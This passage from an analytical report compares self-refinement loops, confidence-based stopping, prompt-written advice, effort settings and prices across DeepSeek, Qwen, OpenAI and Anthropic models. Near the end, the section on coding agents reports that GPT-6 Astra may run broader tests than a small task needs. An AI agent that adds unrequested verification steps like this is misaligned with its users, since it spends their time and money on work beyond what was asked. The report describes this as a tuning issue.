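If the model is sure of a wrong answer, the loop ends and the user gets that answer. This happened on 29.9% of questions, averaged over the seven tests, and accounted for about two-thirds of all errors. On MinervaMath, a set of mostly science and engineering problems, it happened on 53.3% of questions, so more than half of the answers the model accepted were wrong. On Countdown it happened on 5.8%. The model's verdicts are probably more reliable there because a Countdown answer is easy to check by doing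 the arithmetic.

On GSM8K, the model's stated confidence barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones, with a value of 0.505 on a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The model averaged only 1.12 turns and eventually accepted an answer to every question, so its score comes mostly from keeping first answers, with little selection.

Raising the threshold from 0.85 to 0.95 lowered average accuracy from 56.3% to 53.4% and slightly raised the share of stops where the model was confident but wrong. Chen and colleagues suggest that a strict threshold sends correct answers back for revision, which then makes them wrong.

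Some of the variation must have another source. The runs used greedy decoding, which should give the same text each time, so raising the threshold should never shorten a run. Yet the average number of turns fell from 2.99 to 2.85 as the threshold rose from 0.50 to 0.65. The small test sets also add noise. Moving the threshold from 0.85 to 0.90 lowered average accuracy by 4.4 points, but more than half of that drop came from five AIME problems. Accuracy averaged about 53% across the other nine thresholds. That is a safer expectation than 56.3%, and it is still well above the accuracy of any fixed number of turns.

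Tuning the stopping rule alone can't solve this problem, because on some tasks the model's confidence says too little about whether its answer is right. Checking even a small sample of the accepted answers against an outside source would at least show how often the model is confidently wrong.

### Keeping the lessons in a prompt

Some lessons are simple enough to put in the prompt. An instruction to check which unit the question asks for might fix the dachshund problem without training or a second call. Two papers from August 2026 tried to replace long reasoning with such written advice. They don't test refinement loops directly, but the tradeoff is similar because reasoning also uses extra tokens on every query.

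Singh, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Reason Wide, Not Deep*, recorded a model's attempts at 35 to 50 practice tasks in each of four areas. A coding agent analysed the records and wrote a "skill", a list of rules 40 to 130 lines long, based on what had gone wrong. In retail customer service, for example, the model often tried to look up an account before the customer had given an email address. The researchers then added the skill to the model's prompt and turned off the model's reasoning.

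| Tasks completed (%) | GPT-5.4-mini: reasoning | No reasoning | Skill, no reasoning | Qwen3.6-27B: reasoning | No reasoning | Skill, no reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household tasks | 71.3 | 56.7 | 78.7 | 77.3 | 82.7 | 98.0 |
| Spreadsheets | 61.3 | 44.7 | 56.0 | 56.0 | 64.0 | 67.3 |
| Telecom support | 45.0 | 19.2 | 33.3 | 93.3 | 88.3 | 93.3 |
| Retail support | 35.0 | 32.5 | 40.8 | 63.3 | 60.0 | 55.8 |

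With the skill instead of reasoning, GPT-5.4-mini scored 11.7 points lower on telecom and 5.3 lower on spreadsheets, and Qwen scored 7.5 lower on retail. In the other five cases, the skill matched or beat reasoning. Two of those were easy to match or beat, because reasoning made Qwen worse at household tasks and spreadsheets. Each test has only 40 or 50 tasks, run three times. The agent also wrote each skill only once, and another attempt might produce a better or worse one.

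Singh and colleagues attribute the telecom and spreadsheet losses to steps that differ from case to case, such as working out which phone line has the fault. A fixed list of rules can't specify these steps in advance.

The break-even volume is far smaller than LSPO's. A second retail skill, written from records with and without reasoning, cost $1.28 to produce. With this skill, GPT-5.4-mini completed 45.8% of the tasks and wrote 1,016 fewer tokens per conversation than it did with reasoning. Faisal and colleagues give the model's price as $4.50 per million output tokens, so the skill would pay for itself after about 280 conversations.

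That sum leaves out the cost of reading the skill. If the skill is 1,500 tokens long and the model reads it in ten calls per conversation, this costs $0.011 at the input price of $0.75 per million tokens, more than twice the $0.0046 saved. At that price, the skill would never pay for itself on cost alone. If the provider charges a tenth of the price for text it has already processed, the skill still saves money and breaks even after about 370 conversations.

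Faisal and colleagues keep their advice much shorter, adding about 56 tokens to the prompt on average. They ran four small models on programming tasks with reasoning on and off, and picked out the cases where reasoning turned a right answer wrong or a wrong answer right. GPT-5.4-mini explained each case, and GPT-5.4 condensed the explanations into general advice. For predicting whether a program will crash, the advice included checking the values' types, because comparing text with a number causes an error.

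Without reasoning, the advice raised accuracy by an average of 3.5 points over four tasks: 3.9 for Qwen3-4B, 5.0 for Qwen3-8B, 2.2 for Gemma-4-E4B and 2.9 for Gemma-4-E2B. Compared with full reasoning, the Qwen models with advice used 76.7% fewer output tokens but scored 16.8 points lower, so the advice closed only about a fifth of the gap. The Gemma models used 36.0% fewer tokens and scored 1.3 points lower, so the advice closed about two-thirds of a much smaller gap.

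Instead of using the advice, a developer could limit how much the model reasons. Faisal and colleagues tested this on three of the models, capping their reasoning so that they wrote about as much as they did with the advice. The advice gave higher accuracy in five of six comparisons. The exception was Qwen3-4B on predicting a program's input, where capped reasoning scored 6.0 points higher but wrote 329 more tokens.

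How well advice works also depends on the model. Prompts written for one model raised another model's accuracy by only 1.3 points on average, compared with 3.5 points for prompts written for the model itself. The stronger models' work on all 80 prompts cost $41.93, or about 52 cents per prompt, so a developer could afford to write new advice for every base model and retrain only for tasks where advice falls short.

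## How deployed models divide the work between training and inference

The companies behind the leading models train them to reason and check their work, then let customers choose how much reasoning to pay for on each query. DeepSeek and Qwen, two Chinese developers that release their models' weights, have described this training in some detail.

### From a slow model to a fast one

DeepSeek tried an early version of this transfer from inference to training in 2024. R1 was its reasoning model, and V3 was an ordinary model that gave much shorter answers. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the company distilled R1's verification and reflection patterns into V3 while controlling the length and style of V3's answers. DeepSeek says this notably improved V3's reasoning. V3 may have improved by making fewer initial mistakes or by writing brief corrections inside its answers.

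Qwen put the fast and slow models into one set of weights, a step the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) calls "thinking mode fusion". Adhinarta and colleagues explain that the Qwen team fine-tuned the two flagship models on a mixture of examples with and without written reasoning. The smaller models learned both modes from the flagships, partly through on-policy distillation. To turn reasoning off, the software begins the response with an empty reasoning block, and the model answers straight after it. Even after this training, the largest model's accuracy on four benchmarks in maths, coding and science rose smoothly as the team let it reason for longer.

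Qwen's 2026 models kept the switch, and Qwen3.8-27B also has an effort setting. An experiment in *S1Arena-MM* (2026), which tests quick decisions about images, video and other inputs, suggests that the fast mode works differently from the slow mode with its reasoning removed. The researchers turned reasoning on in Qwen3.8-27B and several of Google's Gemma models, but cut the reasoning to nothing before reading the answer. On images and video, these models scored 2.0 to 6.4 points lower than with reasoning turned off, although they wrote no reasoning in either case. A likely explanation is that their developers trained them to answer directly in the fast mode and to rely on their reasoning in the slow mode.

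### Three modes of DeepSeek-V4

DeepSeek now also combines its modes in one model. *Do LLMs Understand Sequential Structure?* (2026) reports that DeepSeek's service names for a chat model and a reasoning model both pointed to V4-Flash, with reasoning off for the chat name and on for the reasoning name.

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) sets out the training. DeepSeek first trained specialist models for areas such as maths and coding, with separate versions for three levels of reasoning called Non-think, High and Max. Each level had its own penalty for long responses and its own length limit. DeepSeek then trained a single model to match more than ten specialists, minimising

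L = Σ wᵢ × KL(student ‖ specialist i)

on responses that the student wrote itself, where wᵢ is the weight given to each specialist. The specialists see the same prompt as the student, so they can't rely on a hint that it lacks, as teachers can in self-distillation.

The table gives the scores of the larger model, V4-Pro, in each mode.

| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, accuracy (%) | Non-think | High | Max |
|---|---|---|---|
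| HMMT 2026 (competition maths) | 31.7 | 94.0 | 95.2 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 72.9 | 89.1 | 90.1 |
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 82.9 | 87.1 | 87.5 |
| SimpleQA-Verified (short factual questions) | 45.0 | 46.2 | 57.9 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 73.6 | 79.4 | 80.6 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line tasks) | 59.1 | 63.3 | 67.9 |

The 63.5-point gap in maths exaggerates the value of reasoning, because DeepSeek gave the modes different context limits. On the first four tests, Non-think had 8,000 tokens, compared with 128,000 for High and 384,000 for Max, so some Non-think solutions may have hit the limit before they were finished. Oddly, the much smaller V4-Flash scored 40.8% on HMMT in Non-think mode, nine points above V4-Pro.

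The gaps on the two coding tests are only 7.0 and 8.8 points. DeepSeek allowed up to 500 steps on these tests, so even without long reasoning, the model in Non-think mode could still refine its code by running it, reading the errors and trying again.

DeepSeek also tested V4-Pro before this training, which gives a rough idea of how much training and inference each contribute. On MMLU-Pro, the earlier version scored 73.5% with five examples in its prompt. Training seems to have added 9.4 points in Non-think mode, and Max mode added another 4.6. But in the same comparison on SimpleQA-Verified, the score fell from 55.2% to 45.0%, so differences in the test set-up clearly matter. The training also covered far more than corrections, and DeepSeek reports no control model trained without them.

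### Training a model to follow an effort setting

V4's successor replaced the three modes with a scale from 1 to 100. In *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), the company explains that the prompt states the effort level and that reinforcement learning subtracts a length penalty from the reward. Up to a cap, the penalty is

k(b) × ℓ / L₀, with k(b) = k₀ × e^(−(b − b_min)/τ)

Here ℓ is the number of reasoning tokens, L₀ is a reference length and b is the effort level. The penalty is largest at b_min, the lowest effort level used in training, where it equals k₀. It falls to about 37% of its previous value each time b rises by τ. The training compares responses only with others at the same effort level.

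In theory, the model should stop reasoning when the penalty for more tokens would exceed the expected reward they add. Suppose a right answer earns a reward of 1, and 1,000 tokens of checking would raise the chance of a right answer by two percentage points. The checking would then add 0.02 to the expected reward. If the penalty for those tokens is 0.04 at low effort and 0.01 at high effort, the model should check its answer only at high effort.

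Low-effort training rewards a model for getting the answer right without a long revision, which is close to what someone replacing a refinement loop wants. But the model can also earn this reward by dropping checks that seldom matter, and the scores don't show which it has done.

Raising the effort level from 25 to 100 increased average accuracy on eight reasoning benchmarks from 67.1% to 76.3% and took about 2.5 times as many tokens. Most of the improvement came from the first increases in effort, and levels between 60 and 80 gave most of the maximum accuracy with less than half the tokens used at 100. DeepSeek's public service offers only levels 50, 75 and 100, so the difference between low (50) and max (100) would be smaller for its customers.

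DeepSeek employees also submit cases where the model failed, and an automated system rebuilds the tools and conditions of each failure as a practice task for reinforcement learning. Training on these tasks may improve the first answer to many later requests, whereas feedback in a refinement loop improves one answer. DeepSeek doesn't report how much these tasks contribute.

### Effort settings and prices of hosted models

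Anthropic and OpenAI sell access to their leading models without releasing the weights. Anthropic charges $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens for Claude Fable 5.2 (Franzen, *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, 2026). OpenAI charges the same prices for GPT-6.2 Astra (Willison, *GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol*, 2026).

These rates don't rise with effort. OpenAI charges the same token prices at every reasoning level, and the earlier Fable 5 worked the same way, according to a Cursor forum thread, *Understanding Model Strength Pricing in Fable*. Reasoning counts as output, so higher effort costs more only because the model writes more. On the main set of tests run by Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra, used 10.3 million output tokens at low effort and 54.3 million at max. At that model's price of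 $50 per million, the output bill would rise from $515 to $2,715.

Neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's top model can run with reasoning turned off. OpenAI's developer guide, *Using GPT-6*, lists this restriction for GPT-6 Astra, although some of the cheaper models can run without reasoning. The software directory TrustList gives the same restriction in its entry *GPT-6.2 Astra*, and its entry *Claude Fable 5.2* lists reasoning as always on, with high effort as the default. Anthropic sells a "fast mode" for Fable 5.2 that generates up to 2.5 times as many tokens per second at double the price, but it doesn't turn reasoning off.

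The highest effort settings can be very expensive. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* page lists averages of $26.54 and 44.1 minutes per task. The model ranked first of 74 in the comparison and generated 275 million output tokens, against a median of 72.8 million. In *Claude Fable 5.2 est toujours plus performant…et encore très cher* (2026), the French technology site LeMagIT judged that the model is worth using only at high effort and is less efficient at medium and low.

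Fable 5.2 also processed 28.3 billion input tokens in those tests, about 100 for each token it generated. At full price, the input would cost about $226,000, compared with $11,000 for the output. Anthropic takes 98% off the price of text that its servers have already processed, which could cut the input cost to about $4,500 if the discount applied to all of it. Long refinement loops would be hard to afford without such discounts, because each step processes the text of the earlier steps again.

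OpenAI offers a "pro" mode that goes beyond max effort. OpenRouter, a company that resells access to models, describes GPT-6 Astra Pro as the same underlying model using far more reasoning tokens, which makes a typical request cost several times as much. It is unclear from this description whether the model uses the extra tokens to revise one answer or to compare several.

OpenAI's guide explains how to set the effort level, but not how the company trained the models to check themselves. Anyone with access to a hosted model can add a refinement loop and measure how much it still improves the answers. Outsiders cannot measure how much of the loop's benefit the model already gained from training on corrections, because they would need a control model trained without corrections.

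### Why coding agents still run tests

A coding agent is a model that edits files and runs commands in a loop until it considers the task finished. Extensive training hasn't stopped these agents from testing their work. According to OpenAI's guide to GPT-6, Astra tests coding work thoroughly before treating it as complete and may run broader tests than a small task needs. OpenAI suggests instructing the model not to write tests for minor, reversible changes. It also suggests a written stopping rule for the refinement loop, under which the model continues testing after the required checks pass only if there are new changes, failures or unresolved concerns.

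Tests remain useful partly because they can give the model information it lacked when it wrote the draft, such as an error caused by an outdated package on the user's computer. Screenshots can do the same. DeepSeek describes V4.1-Flash building web pages, looking at screenshots of them and correcting the problems it finds.

Tests also matter more as tasks get longer. Suppose a task needs ten changes, all of which must be right, and an agent gets each one right 90% of the time. It completes the whole task only 35% of the time. If tests let it find and fix four-fifths of its mistakes, the figure rises to 82%. Better training might raise accuracy per change to 98%, at which point the agent would complete 82% of ten-change tasks without any tests. But on tasks with 100 changes, it would succeed only 13% of the time without tests and 67% with them. (This treats mistakes as independent, which real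 ones seldom are.)

The training also encourages the loop. DeepSeek builds practice tasks from real software projects. Some checks fail at the start and must pass by the end, while others must keep passing throughout. An agent can pass them by writing the right code at once or by testing and repairing it. As with the simplest two-attempt training, the checks don't favor getting it right the first time.

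An agent's effort setting controls how much it explores and verifies as well as how long it thinks. Anthropic's *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code* advises users to raise the effort if Claude skipped a file, didn't run the tests or gave up partway through, and to choose a more capable model if Claude had all the relevant information, clearly tried and still failed. More inference helps with the first kind of failure, while the second usually needs a better-trained model.

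The software around the model can affect accuracy as much as the effort setting. DeepSeek tested V4.1-Flash at maximum effort in eight agent set-ups on DeepSWE, a test of software engineering, and scores ranged from 65.5% to 74.2%. That 8.7-point spread is slightly larger than the 8.2 points gained by raising the effort from 25 to 100 in the best set-up. In most combinations of set-up and test that DeepSeek examined, accuracy didn't rise steadily with effort but levelled off or dipped at some intermediate setting.

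### What the sale of extra computing shows

Customers are willing to pay for higher effort, which suggests that it helps with some of their tasks, and DeepSeek's scores confirm that it can. But sales are weak evidence of how much it helps. A company that charges by the token earns more when its models reason for longer, and a customer who always selects max may never have compared it with medium.

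Sales are even weaker evidence that training has not reproduced the gains from earlier refinement. Anthropic tells customers that a leading model at reduced effort often outperforms an older one at maximum effort. Anthropic gives no scores to support this claim, but DeepSeek's results allow a similar comparison between two generations of its own models.

| Accuracy (%) | V4-Flash, max effort | V4.1-Flash, effort 25 | V4.1-Flash, effort 100 |
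|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE (software) | 54.4 | 66.0 | 74.2 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line tasks) | 82.7 | 82.4 | 90.6 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 89.9 | 89.6 | 90.9 |
| MathArena Apex (very hard maths) | 58.6 | 25.3 | 65.6 |

At effort 25, the new model beats the old model's best score on DeepSWE by 11.6 points and comes within half a point of it on the command-line and science tests. On these three tests, the new model no longer needs maximum effort to roughly match what the old one achieved at maximum effort. More effort adds another 1.3 to 8.2 points. On the hardest maths, however, the new model needs long reasoning even to match its predecessor.

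Training on corrections can't be credited with all of this improvement. V4.1-Flash also has about twice as many parameters as V4-Flash and was trained on 45 trillion tokens of text and images, up from 32 trillion tokens. DeepSeek doesn't separate the effects of these changes.

OpenAI reports a similar change between its own models. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* says that both give better results on demanding tasks with fewer output tokens. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work, GPT-6.2 Astra beat its predecessor by 5.2 points and cost less than a third as much to run, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026). Part of the saving came from lower prices, which fell by 60% for text that the servers had already processed and by 20% for everything else. If the mix of token types stayed the same,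 the new model must have used at least a sixth fewer tokens, and probably far fewer.

The highest setting may still use more computing than before. Willison asked both Astra models to draw a pelican riding a bicycle. At high effort, the drawing cost 18.37 cents with GPT-6 Astra and 11.55 cents with GPT-6.2 Astra. At max, the cost rose from 63.21 cents to 88.71 cents, even though GPT-6.2 Astra has lower prices. One drawing per setting is too little to establish a trend, but it shows how a model can become cheaper for ordinary use while its maker sells more computing at the highest setting.
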